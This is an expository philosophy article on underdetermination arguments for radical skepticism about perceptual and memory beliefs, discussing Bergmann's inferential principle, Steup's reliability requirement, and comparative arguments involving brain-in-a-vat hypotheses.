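# Underdetermination Arguments for Radical Skepticism about Perception and Memory

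## What the radical skeptic denies, and the terms of the dispute

Radical skepticism is the view that whole classes of ordinary beliefs are unjustified, including beliefs from perception about a person's present surroundings and beliefs from memory about the past. Underdetermination arguments are one family of arguments for this view. They start from the fact that a person could have exactly the same experiences and apparent memories (states of seeming to remember something, whether or not it happened) even if the beliefs based on them were false. They conclude that the experiences and apparent memories do not justify those beliefs.

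Ruth is sitting in her kitchen. The light is good and her eyes are fine. She has a visual experience as of a table, and believes that there is a table in front of her. She had breakfast three hours ago, seems to remember eating porridge, and believes that she did. The radical skeptic holds that neither of these ordinary beliefs is justified.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Skepticism* separates doubts about the standing of a belief from doubts about whether some kind of thing, such as the self or God, exists. The skeptical arguments about perception and memory raise only the first kind of doubt. The skeptic does not claim that there is no table, or that Ruth skipped breakfast. If the arguments succeed, Ruth should suspend judgment about whether there is a table.

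### Justification, knowledge and certainty

To call a belief justified is to evaluate it, and people often use "justified" and "rational" interchangeably. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* points out that some kinds of rationality have nothing to do with a belief's epistemic standing. If believing that she will recover helps a patient sleep, she may do well to believe it, but that benefit is not evidence that she will recover. The kind of justification at issue in Ruth's case depends on what Echeverri (2025), in *Skepticism*, calls epistemic reasons, which are considerations that count for or against the truth of a belief.

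A person can have justification for a proposition without holding a justified belief in it. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, describe someone who has learned that Simon told people to expect him at home, and who knows that he is trustworthy. She has justification to believe that Simon is probably home even if she never forms the belief (propositional justification). To have a justified belief (doxastic justification), she must form it on the basis of those reasons, not on a whim. Even a belief based on good reasons can be unjustified if the person reasons badly from them. In a case Silva and Oliveira take from John Turri, two jurors know the same damning facts about a defendant, and one of them concludes that he is guilty because a tea-leaf reading indicated that such facts make guilt likely.

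The skeptical arguments challenge propositional justification. If Ruth's experience gives her no justification for the proposition that there is a table, then basing her belief on that experience, however carefully, cannot justify it. A skeptic could instead challenge whether people base their beliefs on their evidence. Jonathan Schaffer's "debasing demon", which Silva and Oliveira also describe, makes its victims form beliefs by blind guessing while it seems to them that they followed the evidence. This is a different challenge because the victims' evidence may still be good.

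Unlike knowledge, justification does not require truth. If someone has replaced Ruth's table with a flawless hologram, her belief is false, but most people would still call it reasonable. Even a justified belief that happens to be true can fall short of knowledge, as when someone reads the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, uses the difference between knowledge and justification to show that changing the wording of an argument against knowledge is not enough to make it an argument against justification. Someone deceived by a demon cannot know that no demon is deceiving her, because that is false. She might still be justified in believing it, so the skeptic about justification has more to prove.

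She also establishes more if she succeeds. Echeverri observes that where knowledge requires reasons, someone who loses the reasons also loses the knowledge, but someone can lack knowledge for another cause and still have reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* contains an argument that losing the knowledge also means losing the reasons, since someone who knows that she does not know a thing should, plausibly, suspend judgment about it. That step looks doubtful, because someone who holds one of ten million lottery tickets can admit that she does not know it will lose and still seem entirely reasonable in believing that it will.

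Justification comes in degrees, from bare plausibility to absolute certainty. The radical skeptic claims that Ruth's belief does not reach even the modest degree at which believing is more reasonable than suspending judgment. If the skeptic claimed only that the belief falls short of certainty, most philosophers would agree. Pryor grants at the outset that perception gives nobody conclusive knowledge of their surroundings.

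### Evidence and the gap it leaves

Bergmann (2025), in *Précis of Radical Skepticism and Epistemic Intuition*, takes a person's evidence to consist of her conscious mental states, including seemings, which are states in which something strikes her as being so. On this view, Ruth's evidence for the table is her visual experience, and her evidence for the porridge is her apparent memory. Timothy Williamson instead holds that a person's evidence is whatever she knows, which would give Ruth better evidence than a deceived counterpart with identical experiences. Pryor prefers not to call experiences "evidence" at all, because the word suggests that Ruth reasons from premises about her own mind. The skeptical arguments are easiest to state using Bergmann's sense of "evidence", though whether it is the right sense is part of the dispute.

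One proposition entails another when it is impossible for the first to be true and the second false. For example, Anne's having two brothers entails that she has at least one. But Ruth's having an experience as of a table does not entail that there is a table, and her seeming to remember eating porridge does not entail that she ate any. Underdetermination arguments start from this lack of entailment.

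Infallibilism, the view that evidence justifies a belief only if it guarantees that the belief is true, leads directly from the gap to skepticism. Most epistemologists are fallibilists, meaning that they reject this view. But infallibilism about knowledge has had able defenders. In the 1970s Peter Unger compared "know" with "flat". People call roads flat, but every road has some bumps, so strictly speaking no road is flat. He concluded that, in the same strict sense, nobody knows anything. The comparison is less persuasive for "justified", because people readily call beliefs justified while admitting that those beliefs could be wrong.

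Anthony Brueckner, whose work on the structure of skeptical arguments began much of the current debate, held that the underdetermination argument rests on an infallibility principle. Briesen (2010) remarks in *Reconsidering Closure, Underdetermination, and Infallibilism* that if Brueckner were right, fallibilists could justifiably dismiss the argument. A skeptic who wants to challenge fallibilists therefore needs premises they can accept.

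Beliefs also differ in whether they are inferred from other beliefs. Suppose Ruth sees crumbs and concludes that her son has been in the kitchen. That belief is inferential because she bases it on her belief about the crumbs, and its justification depends at least partly on the justification of that other belief. Her belief that there is a table does not seem inferential, since she forms it just by looking. She might infer what she ate for breakfast from the bowl in the sink, but normally she just remembers. If a noninferential belief is justified, its justification does not depend on the believer's having justification for other propositions from which she could infer it. This leaves open whether beliefs formed without inference can be justified when no good supporting argument is available, and Bergmann sorts the main replies to the skeptic by their answer to that question.

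A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. If Ruth's husband reminds her that the porridge ran out yesterday and they had eggs, she has a reason to think her belief false. If she learns that she has taken a drug that causes false memories, she can no longer rely on her memory of breakfast, even though she has learned nothing new about the breakfast itself. The skeptic argues that Ruth had no justification for a defeater to remove, and does not point to any sign that something went wrong this morning.

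Philosophers of science use "underdetermination" for a related but narrower problem, in which two theories fit all the available data, so the data do not settle which is true. Supporters of both theories trust the same instrument readings and laboratory notebook, and a new experiment may one day favor one theory over the other. The radical skeptic doubts the readings and the notebook too, and any new experiment would only give Ruth one more experience.

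### How far the doubt extends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it ordinary skepticism to deny knowledge that people never thought they had, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Philosophical skepticism is directed at what people take for granted, and appealing to other things they take for granted does not answer it. If Ruth has an ordinary suspicion that a table is a stage prop, she can settle it by knocking on the table and relying on her other perceptual beliefs. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the contrast with two films, *The Truman Show* and *The Matrix*. Truman lives on an enormous television set and can discover this by sailing to the edge of it. A person plugged into the Matrix gets all her experience from a computer, so looking harder only gives her more experience from the same computer.

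A skeptic about induction accepts what Ruth learns by direct experience and deduction, and so does not dispute her belief about the table. This skeptic challenges beliefs that go beyond those sources, such as her belief that the sun will come up tomorrow. David Hume argued that such beliefs depend on the principle that things not yet experienced will resemble those already experienced. Deduction cannot establish that principle, because it is not a necessary truth, and an inductive argument for it would assume it. The radical skeptic about perception challenges the starting points that the skeptic about induction grants. In a way, so does the skeptic about memory, since we can use yesterday's sunrise as a premise only because somebody remembers it or left a record of it.

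Universal skepticism denies justification to every belief, including Ruth's belief that it *seems* to her that there is a table. Its main support is a regress argument. If every belief needs a reason, and every reason is a belief that needs another, then the chain of reasons goes on forever, circles back on itself, or stops arbitrarily. One objection to the universal skeptic is that her own premises must be unjustified too. The skeptic about perception is less vulnerable to this objection because she can argue without using any perceptual belief as a premise.

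### The skeptical hypotheses

A skeptical hypothesis describes a situation in which Ruth has the experiences she has now, but the ordinary beliefs she bases on them are false. In *Epistemic Angst*, Pritchard (2018) distinguishes the good case, in which a person is in normal, favorable conditions, from the matching bad case, in which she is a victim of the hypothesis. By stipulation, she cannot tell her experiences in one case from those in the other. One can use such a hypothesis without thinking it likely.

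Dreaming is the oldest of the modern examples. René Descartes argued in 1641 that there are no sure signs by which to tell waking from sleep, and Barry Stroud later stated the principle that whatever a person can experience awake, she can also dream. Critics from J. L. Austin onward have replied that dreams are less vivid and coherent than waking life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* recounts. Another drawback for the skeptic is that dreamers are sometimes right. For example, Ruth could have fallen asleep at the kitchen table and be dreaming of a kitchen table.

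Descartes also imagined a demon who uses godlike powers to deceive. The demon can be as thorough as the argument needs, so coherence and vividness no longer help show that an experience is real. But the hypothesis gives the demon powers that nobody can explain. Most recent writers instead use the brain in a vat, a scenario that Rebus Community's *Skepticism* traces to Gilbert Harman in 1973 and to Hilary Putnam, who popularized it in 1981. In this version, Ruth is a bodiless brain in a tank of nutrients, and a computer stimulates her nerve endings just as a body in a kitchen would.

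Putnam thought that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis undermines itself. A brain that had always been in a vat would never have had any contact with brains or vats, so its words "brain" and "vat" could not refer to them, and it could not even think that it was a brain in a vat. Skeptics can avoid that argument by making the envatment recent. Suppose that surgeons removed Ruth's brain an hour ago and put it in a vat. She learned her words in the ordinary way, so "table" still means table, and her belief that there is one in front of her is false. David Christensen judged this recent-envatment hypothesis as troubling as the original. Others think that common knowledge about the state of surgery rules it out, but that reply works only if the skeptic grants that we have such knowledge.

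In the shortened story, however, Ruth's belief about the porridge is true, because she ate breakfast three hours ago, when her brain was still in her head. To threaten that belief, the skeptic needs a different hypothesis, such as Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world came into being five minutes ago, with people who seem to remember an unreal past.

### A paradox with few believers

Few philosophers accept the skeptic's conclusion. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 5.44 percent accepted or leaned toward skepticism about the external world. The argument interests the others because it has the form of a paradox, with plausible-looking premises that logically entail a conclusion these philosophers cannot believe. One premise is a requirement for justification, and another is that evidence like Ruth's does not meet it. If both are true, her belief about the table is unjustified,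 and so are everyone else's beliefs like it.

If we treat the argument this way, incredulity is not an adequate answer. As Echeverri says, anyone who wants to dismiss the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. But an answer does not have to convert an opponent. Pryor distinguishes the ambitious project of refuting the skeptic using only what she allows from the modest project of finding the faulty premise, in which we may rely on anything that people outside the argument reasonably believe. Pryor thinks the ambitious project is unlikely to succeed and pursues the modest one.

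It also matters whether the skeptic's premises come from theory or from common sense. Pritchard would most like to show that one of them is contentious theory mistaken for common sense, because we could then drop it without loss. If the premises instead belong to the way people already think about reasons, any escape requires revising that way of thinking. Tana (2023), in *Motivating (Underdetermination) Scepticism*, argues that the skeptical problem arises from requirements that epistemologists themselves want to endorse. Adam Leite holds that people's pre-philosophical outlook contains enough to neutralize the challenge without epistemological theory. Wright (2025), in *So Was Moore Basically Right*, replies that the best skeptical paradoxes arise within that outlook.

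### From Descartes to the present debate

For the ancient Greek skeptics, skepticism was a way of life. They set arguments against one another until they could no longer decide between them, and found that freedom from distress followed. Descartes used doubt as a stage on the way to firm foundations for science. Hume, in 1739, extended doubt to every question of fact, including whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

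In the later twentieth century, the discussion was mostly about knowledge. After Fred Dretske's work in 1970 and Robert Nozick's in 1981, much of it concerned closure, roughly the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that it entails another, also knows the other. Brueckner's 1994 paper shifted attention to the structure of the skeptic's reasoning and the role of underdetermination in it. Pryor then reformulated the reasoning to threaten justification as well as knowledge, and Pritchard has argued that closure and underdetermination produce two distinct paradoxes, which may need separate treatment. In a 2021 book, Bergmann ranks underdetermination arguments as the radical skeptic's best.

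## The argument from the gap between experience and the external world

Ruth could have her present visual experience even if there were no table in her kitchen. In *Radical skepticism and epistemic intuition*, Bergmann (2021) uses this gap between experience and truth to build what he regards as the best argument for skepticism about perception. He is not a skeptic himself, and he thinks one of the argument's premises, a general principle about when evidence justifies a belief, is false.

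### The steps

Chudnoff, in *Skepticism Is Wrong for General Reasons*, summarizes the reasoning informally and quotes the principle. A reconstruction from that summary, applied to Ruth, runs as follows:

1. If a belief rests noninferentially on some evidence, and having the evidence does not entail that the belief is true, then the evidence justifies the belief only if the believer is able to infer the belief from it by good reasoning.
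2. Ruth's belief that there is a table rests noninferentially on her visual experience.
3. If that belief is justified, its justification depends on the experience.
4. Ruth's having the experience does not entail that there is a table.
5. Ruth is not able to infer by good reasoning, from the fact that she has the experience, that there is a table.
6. So Ruth's belief that there is a table is unjustified.

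Premise 1 is the inferential underdetermination principle. Given the gap, it implies that Ruth's experience justifies her belief only if she can infer the belief from the experience. She cannot, so the experience does not justify the belief, and by premise 3 nothing else could. Her situation is about as favorable as perception gets, with good light, healthy eyes and a large object close by, so if her belief is unjustified, everyone's perceptual beliefs about their surroundings are too.

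The skeptic's argument does not depend much on the claim that Ruth makes no inference. If psychologists found that she makes one unconsciously, the skeptic would reply that it cannot be a good inference, for the reasons that support premise 5. Premise 3 answers a different objection, that Ruth's memory of buying the table justifies her belief without help from her present experience. She learned about the purchase through perception, so the skeptic can ask the same question about that earlier perception.

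Premise 4 depends on what Ruth's evidence is. If it is a conscious state that a brain in a vat could share, it cannot guarantee that there is a table. Epistemological disjunctivists hold that in good conditions her evidence can be the fact that she *sees that* there is a table, and nobody can see that there is a table unless there is one. If they are right, the principle does not apply to Ruth, because her evidence guarantees that there is a table. Bergmann objects that disjunctivism conflicts with a strong intuition that Ruth and a deceived twin with the same experiences are equally justified. Pritchard (2022), in *Scepticism and Commonsense*, replies that people routinely cite seeing something as a reason for believing it, and that the intuition about the twin may come from philosophical theory rather than common sense. In later replies to critics, Bergmann is more confident that the skeptic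 is mistaken than that the disjunctivist is.

The reasoning that Ruth lacks, according to premise 5, need not be deductive. An argument that made the table merely probable would be enough. But to get from "I have an experience as of a table" to "there is probably a table", she needs a linking claim, such as that her visual experiences are mostly accurate. Reflection alone does not seem able to establish that claim. She could cite the times her eyes have been accurate, but she knows about those only through perception and memory. Bergmann insists that anyone who wants an argument before trusting perception has to set aside what perception has taught them. The best-known attempts to respect this restriction are explanatory arguments, on which a real table best explains the experience, and Bergmann thinks they fail.

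### An argument without a demon or a demand for certainty

To show that experience does not entail the presence of a table, the skeptic needs only one possible case in which someone has the experience and there is no table, such as a good hologram or an ordinary hallucination. None of the premises involves a demon, a dream or a vat, so the skeptic can ignore the question of whether dreams are as vivid as waking life and much of the dispute about whether a brain in a vat could think that it was one. The conclusion still covers all perceptual beliefs, because the same gap separates each of them from the experience it is based on.

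Facts about global scenarios may still be relevant, though. Suppose a philosopher showed by reflection alone that most of a person's perceptual beliefs must be true. Ruth would then have the link she lacked, and could infer from her experience that a table is probably there. That result would threaten premise 5 even though the skeptic never mentioned a global scenario.

The argument also differs from infallibilism, because a belief can satisfy the inferential underdetermination principle through good inference, without a guarantee of truth. Ruth's belief that her son has been in the kitchen meets this standard if she can reason well from the crumbs to that conclusion, even though somebody else might have left them. Fallibilists therefore cannot dismiss the argument just by pointing out that justified beliefs can be false.

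Fallibilists may still find the principle less accommodating than it looks. As Chudnoff puts it, a belief based on experience is justified only if error is impossible or an argument supplements the experience. Without a good argument, then, the experience must guarantee that the belief is true. Many fallibilists think that experience gives direct but imperfect support to beliefs about tables, and the principle rules that out from the start. They must therefore reject the principle, which they can do consistently, though Bergmann's skeptic tries to make that uncomfortable.

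Bergmann ranks this argument above its rivals because of what the skeptic asks people to grant. In his book, he sorts arguments and replies partly by whether they overestimate or underestimate the appeal of skepticism. According to Pritchard, Bergmann thinks that several well-known replies overestimate it by conceding that nobody can know that radical skeptical hypotheses are false. A skeptic who starts from the premise that Ruth does not know that she is not a brain in a vat asks for the same concession. Someone who finds the demon hypothesis ridiculous, as Bergmann does, has little reason to make that concession.

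The gap argument requires no such concession. According to Chudnoff, Bergmann would accept every explicit step in an informal statement of the argument but rejects its unstated principle. Because the argument concerns only perception, it is also less open than a regress argument to the charge of undermining its own premises.

Pritchard thinks that Bergmann dismisses the alternatives too quickly. Some philosophers whom Bergmann accuses of conceding too much reply that they concede nothing, because people do not ordinarily claim to know that skeptical hypotheses are false. So the ranking of the arguments depends partly on a disputed view of what common sense includes. This dispute does not damage the argument itself, which we can assess without deciding whether it is the best one.

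### Bill and Phil

To motivate the principle, Bergmann offers two cases in which a person without a good argument also seems to lack justification. In one, a witness thinks he saw Bill commit a murder. He then learns that Bill has an identical twin, Phil, and he cannot establish which brother he saw. If he goes on believing that it was Bill, his belief is unjustified. The principle explains why, since the witness's experience does not entail that Bill was the murderer, and he cannot infer from it that the murderer was Bill rather than Phil.

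Chudnoff agrees that the belief is unjustified but denies that the case supports the principle, because the possibility of error is not the same as its probability. The witness could have been wrong all along, but a mistake becomes likely, perhaps as likely as not, only when he hears about Phil. On this account, the news about Phil is a defeater because it removes justification that the witness had until then. Ruth has had no such news about her table.

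Suppose that Phil exists but the witness has never heard of him. The gap between experience and truth is as wide as before, yet most people would now call the belief reasonable. The skeptic can answer this apparent counterexample to the principle by pointing out that the witness had a good argument before he heard about Phil. He knew that few people have identical twins, so a man who looked exactly like Bill was very probably Bill. He lost this argument when he heard about Phil. On this reading, the principle gives the right verdict both before and after the news, and so does Chudnoff's explanation in terms of a defeater.

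To separate the two explanations, we would need a witness who has heard nothing about a twin and also has no idea how common lookalikes are. Such a person is hard to imagine, and judgments about him are much less firm than judgments about the original witness. Some people will say he should suspend judgment, and others that he may trust his eyes until some doubt arises. The repaired case is now nearly the same as Ruth's, so it cannot do much to settle what we should say about her.

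### The novice and the expert

In the other case, a novice and an expert look at the same object and have the same experience. Suppose they both see a small brown bird at a feeder and come to believe it is a dunnock. Only the expert's belief is justified. Since their experiences match, something else must explain the difference. According to the principle, the difference is that the expert can infer what kind of bird it is from how it looks, and the novice cannot.

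Chudnoff rejects the assumption that their experiences match. Expertise changes how things look, so the bird looks different to someone who has spent years watching dunnocks. If so, the expert may have better perceptual evidence, and the case does not show that she also needs an argument.

The skeptic might respond by defining "experience" narrowly, as an awareness of colors and shapes, so that two people with equally good eyesight could share it. Even then, the bird may seem to the expert to be a dunnock and to the novice to be only a bird. Bergmann counts seemings as evidence, so the two would still have different evidence on his view.

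A more promising way to repair the example is to give the novice the same seeming as the expert. Suppose a hypnotist has caused small brown birds to strike him as dunnocks, and he has forgotten the session. His experience now matches the expert's in colors, shapes and seeming, but his belief still looks worse than hers. This version avoids Chudnoff's objection, and the principle explains the difference between the two beliefs. The expert knows that a gray breast and a thin bill are marks of a dunnock, so she can argue from what she sees. But a rival explanation, which does not appeal to arguments, is that her seeming is far more likely to be right because it comes from training and his comes from hypnosis.

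We could try to decide between these explanations by imagining an expert who has forgotten the marks she once learned and now just recognizes dunnocks. Most people would probably still call her belief justified. A defender of the principle can say that she has another argument, from her past success. But she learned of that success through perception and memory, just as the other expert learned about breasts and bills. If good reasoning may use premises from those sources, Ruth can reason that her eyesight has served her well, so there is probably a table in front of her. Premise 5 is then false. If good reasoning may not use such premises, the expert has no good argument either, and the principle no longer explains why her belief is better than the novice's.

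The skeptic can answer this dilemma. Good reasoning has to start from justified premises, and the bird case assumes that the expert's other perceptual beliefs are justified, whereas the argument about Ruth calls all such beliefs into question together. This answer removes the inconsistency, but it reduces what the bird case can prove. Nobody doubts that the novice is justified in believing that there is a brown bird at the feeder, although he could be hallucinating. The case makes it plausible that a person needs supporting knowledge to classify a bird, but the claim that he needs an argument to be justified in believing that there is a bird is much stronger.

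### A gap, and a reason to worry about it

Bergmann extends the principle to beliefs that people form by intuition, such as the belief that the opposite angles formed by two crossing lines are equal. He first has to revise it, because the intuition trivially entails the belief. Opposite angles are necessarily equal, so no one could have the intuition while the belief was false. Yet equally compelling intuitions have turned out to be false, such as the intuition that there are more rational numbers than natural numbers. The revised principle therefore applies when a person cannot independently *see* that the evidence entails the belief. Bergmann holds that the same key idea lies behind both versions.

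Chudnoff thinks the original and revised principles express different ideas. The original applies wherever evidence fails to guarantee a belief, whether or not the believer has noticed. On his reading, the revised one applies when a person has some reason to think her evidence may be misleading, or has been caused to think so. He calls the original principle "simply false" but grants that something like the revised one might be true, since such a thought can defeat a person's justification or just unsettle her enough to stop her believing.

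This distinction helps explain why the story of the twins is so persuasive. The witness has evidence that could mislead him, and he has also learned something that gives him a reason to doubt it. So his case fits a principle about defeaters at least as well as it fits the principle the skeptic uses against Ruth.

A skeptic might say that now that Ruth has thought about holograms and vats, she too is aware that her experience may be misleading, and so she too needs an argument. But this argument would threaten only people who have considered the possibility of error, and would leave most of the world's perceptual beliefs alone. It would also treat the thought that a mistake is possible as evidence that one has occurred, which is what Chudnoff objected to in the case of Bill and Phil.

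### Whether the principle is the skeptic's own

Kevin McCain raises a different objection in *Explaining Epistemic Intuitions* (2023). He argues that Bergmann misstates the key principle of the skeptical argument, and that much of the motivation for Bergmann's reply is therefore only apparent. That reply gives more weight to common-sense judgments about particular beliefs than to the skeptic's principles. McCain prefers a related method in which explanation has a larger role.

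The principle makes justification depend on what the believer is *able to infer*, which a skeptic might not want. A four-year-old who sees a table may be unable to follow any argument from experiences to tables. If so, under Bergmann's formulation, she would lack justification even if philosophers found a flawless argument. A skeptic whose basic thought is that experience does not support beliefs about tables doesn't need this condition, and could require only that the evidence support the belief, whether or not the believer can explain how.

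The choice of principle affects the replies. If the skeptic requires only real support, an opponent who thinks that tables best explain our experiences can accept the requirement and argue that ordinary beliefs meet it, children's as well as philosophers'. Under Bergmann's wording, the opponent must also show that ordinary people can carry out the inference, which is harder. So the worry that this wording makes inferential replies look weaker than they are has some merit. But Bergmann's main objection to those replies is that no good argument from experience to tables exists, and if he is right, a weaker requirement would not save them.

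### Justification for trusting one's seemings

In a symposium on Bergmann's book in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, Matthias Steup defends another requirement that a skeptic can use. As Bergmann states it, a belief is justified only if the believer has higher-order evidence that the evidence it rests on is reliable. If it looks to Ruth as if there is a table, she also needs evidence that such appearances are reliable before her belief in the table is justified. The skeptic then adds that nobody can have such evidence about perception, because reflection alone does not show that perception is reliable, and an appeal to its past success relies on perception and memory. The skeptic concludes that perceptual seemings justify nothing.

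For this argument, it is enough that Ruth has evidence that her eyesight is reliable, even if she never reasons from it and cannot infer that there is a table. Steup's requirement is more demanding in another respect, because it makes no exception for beliefs whose truth the evidence guarantees. The inferential underdetermination principle exempts such beliefs, which would seem to include Ruth's belief that she is having a certain experience. A skeptic who adopts Steup's requirement may therefore end up casting doubt on beliefs about the mind as well as beliefs about tables.

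Steup accepts the requirement but rejects the skeptical conclusion, because he thinks people can meet the requirement. One of his reasons for accepting it is that a perceptual seeming does not entail that things are as they seem, and evidence of reliability bridges that gap. Another is that a person with such evidence can offer a reply to a skeptic who asks why a seeming should count as a reason at all.

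Bergmann objects that neither reason holds up once we specify the requirement. If Ruth had to *believe* that her experience is reliable, she would need evidence for that belief, a further belief about the reliability of that evidence, and so on without end. Bergmann thinks the regress returns even if she only has to be capable of holding such beliefs. That leaves a requirement she could meet without being able to think of her experience as reliable, but then it is hard to see how the evidence helps her bridge any gap, or what she could say to the skeptic.

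A defender of the requirement could reply that most adults who have evidence of reliability can form the belief if they stop to think, and so can answer the skeptic, even though the requirement does not oblige them to form it. This seems right about adults, but it leaves Bergmann's point about the gap mostly intact. If evidence of reliability can support a perceptual belief even when the believer has no view about that evidence, we may wonder why the original experience could not support the belief by itself.

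Steup addresses how anyone could meet this requirement in the first place. He accepts that perception justifies beliefs only if we have evidence that it is reliable, and that we have such evidence only if perception justifies beliefs. He argues that this circle is harmless as long as neither the justification nor the evidence has to come first. On his account, a child builds up many perceptual beliefs that fit together, and at some point gains the justification and the evidence of reliability at the same time. Steup compares the two to the clownfish and the sea anemone, which evolved together and cannot now live without each other.

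Bergmann answers that the problem is dependence, not timing. Nothing can bring itself into existence, even if cause and effect are simultaneous. The clownfish is a poor comparison because each generation of fish depended on earlier anemones, and each generation of anemones on earlier fish, so no two creatures depended on each other to come into existence. Steup could say that perception starts with a little unverified justification and builds evidence of its reliability from there. But then some perceptual beliefs would be justified without evidence of reliability, which the requirement rules out.

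Bergmann seems to have the better of this exchange. Steup's reason for the requirement was that evidence of reliability bridges the gap between experience and the external world, which makes it part of what justifies perceptual beliefs. It cannot help justify them if it depends on their already being justified. The circle would be harmless if the requirement claimed only that perceptual justification and evidence of reliability are inseparable, like the two sides of a coin. But anyone who accepts the requirement for Steup's reason will find it hard to avoid the skeptic's conclusion, so a good deal depends on whether the gap needs to be bridged at all.

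## The argument from rival hypotheses the evidence does not favor

A skeptic can argue from underdetermination without demanding an inference. In most published versions of the argument, she compares an ordinary belief with a rival hypothesis and claims that the evidence does not favor the belief over the rival.

Vogel (2003), in *Varieties of Skepticism*, introduces the idea with an art historian who wants to know whether a picture is by Rembrandt or one of his students. The signature reads "Rembrandt", but the handwriting is unusual, and somebody added it some time after the picture was painted. Most of the brushwork is typical of Rembrandt, but a few oddities could mean that another painter was involved or that Rembrandt never quite finished. Both hypotheses explain this evidence equally well, so if the historian settles on Rembrandt and is right, she has made a lucky guess.

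Vogel prefers the principle that a person can know a proposition only if it has more "epistemic merit" for her than its competitors. This principle explains the historian's ignorance and allows for knowledge by induction. Vogel rejects a stronger principle, on which nobody knows a proposition if some competitor is logically compatible with all the evidence, because it would rule out all such knowledge.

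### Comparing the table with the vat

The corresponding principle for justification is the comparative underdetermination principle. It holds that evidence justifies a belief only if it favors that belief over every alternative known to be incompatible with it. Evidence favors one proposition over another when it makes the first more reasonable to believe. Let p be the proposition that there is a table in front of Ruth. Let SH be a skeptical hypothesis on which there is no table, and Ruth is a brain in a vat with exactly her present experiences. The skeptic can then argue:

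1. Ruth's evidence justifies p only if it favors p over SH.
2. Her evidence does not favor p over SH.
3. So her evidence does not justify p.
4. If Ruth is justified in believing p, her evidence justifies it.
5. So Ruth is not justified in believing p.
6. If Ruth knows p, she is justified in believing it.
7. So Ruth does not know p.

Brueckner's shorter 1994 version, quoted in the blog post *Closure vs underdetermination versions of scepticism* (2021), moves directly from the claim that the evidence does not favor p to a lack of justification, and from there to a lack of knowledge. Briesen points out that these moves depend on two further premises, listed here as 4 and 6. Premise 4 is, in effect, that all justification comes from evidence. Philosophers who think people have a default right to trust their senses can accept everything up to step 3 and still hold that Ruth is justified. Premise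 6 is that knowledge requires justification. Someone who denies it can accept everything up to step 5 and still hold that Ruth knows there is a table. Briesen calls both premises very controversial but grants them to concentrate on premise 2.

Premise 1 looks hard to deny. In *The Sources of Scepticism*, Pritchard defends a version of it for what he calls rationally grounded knowledge. He says that if it were false, a person could have rationally grounded knowledge that she was sitting down while recognizing that she had no better reason to think so than to think that she was standing.

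Some philosophers accept this verdict about sitting and standing but deny that it extends to brains in vats. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Echeverri illustrates their view with someone who sees a zebra in a place where crocodiles are common. Her reasons should favor "that is a zebra" over "that is a crocodile", and they easily do, because she sees stripes and fur. On this view, her reasons need not favor "that is a zebra" over "I am a brain in a vat", because she could not easily have been a brain in a vat where she lives. Critics reply that a demand can be unreasonable to make in conversation even though it follows from a true principle. The rest of the dispute over this argument is mostly about premise 2.

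### How it differs from the demand for an inference

The comparative argument does not require Ruth to be able to infer that there is a table. Her experience might favor p over SH directly, or because tables explain the experience better than vats do, whether or not she could follow the explanation. A philosopher who thinks that perceptual beliefs have noninferential justification must reject the inferential principle but can accept the comparative principle and deny premise 2.

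In return, the skeptic needs a suitable rival hypothesis. An ordinary hologram will not do, because Ruth has good reason to think that nobody has installed one in her kitchen. People can normally detect even a drug-induced hallucination. *Scepticism and Possibilities* notes that they can test their blood or compare their experiences with other people's. The skeptic therefore turns to a global hypothesis, on which the computer would also produce the experience of the blood test. This brings back the disputes over whether such hypotheses make sense, which the argument from the gap mostly avoided.

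### What follows from having the same evidence

Pritchard writes in *Epistemic Angst* that premise 2 "seems undeniable", because a brain in a vat could not distinguish its experiences from everyday ones. The underlying claim is that a person has exactly the same evidence in the good case and the bad case, which Brueckner calls the sameness of evidence lemma. Briesen finds the lemma plausible if perceptual evidence consists of seemings, since the skeptic designs her hypothesis so that everything seems the same in both cases. Disjunctivists and Williamson reject the lemma because they think people have better evidence in the good case.

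But premise 2 does not follow even if the lemma is true. Smith, in *Underdetermination and Closure*, gives the example of a fair six-sided die that lands out of view. The person who threw it has the same evidence whether it landed on six or on a lower number. Yet that evidence clearly favors the proposition that it landed on a number from one to five over the proposition that it landed on six. So evidence can favor one hypothesis over another even though a person would have had exactly the same evidence if the other had been true.

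The lemma implies that if Ruth's experience supports the belief that there is a table, then her envatted twin's experience supports it too. Pritchard connects premise 2 with the "new evil demon intuition", that Ruth has no better rational basis for her beliefs than her twin has. Many people who share this intuition think that both are reasonable. On their view, both have evidence that favors a table, but the twin's evidence is misleading.

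To reach premise 2, the skeptic must add that the twin's evidence does not favor there being a table. Heather Logue states this addition explicitly in a version of the argument that Smith discusses. She in effect replaces premise 2 with two claims. The first is that Ruth's support would not favor p over SH if SH were true, and the second is that her support is the same whether or not SH is true. Disjunctivists attack the second claim. Smith thinks other opponents can instead ask why they should accept the first. Fallibilists already allow that evidence can favor a falsehood, as it does when a flawless hologram replaces the table.

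### Smith's proof

Smith looks for a general principle about evidence that would support premise 2, and he argues that the obvious candidates lead to infallibilism. Let E be a complete description of Ruth's present experiences, including her apparent memories. One candidate, which we can call the consistency principle, is that if Y is incompatible with X but consistent with E, then Ruth's evidence does not favor X over Y. Since SH is consistent with E, premise 2 follows immediately. But so does something much stronger:

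1. Suppose that Ruth's evidence favors X over every proposition incompatible with X.
2. By the consistency principle, none of those propositions is consistent with E.
3. Not-X is one of those propositions, so not-X is inconsistent with E.
4. If E and not-X cannot both be true, then E entails X.

Evidence would therefore favor a proposition over all its rivals only by entailing it. Together with the comparative underdetermination principle, this means that evidence justifies only the beliefs it entails, which is infallibilism. The comparative principle applies only to alternatives that a person knows to be incompatible with her belief, but the result still follows, because anyone who understands X can see that not-X is incompatible with it. Brueckner had already noticed this consequence in 1994 and called it an "embarrassment" for the skeptic.

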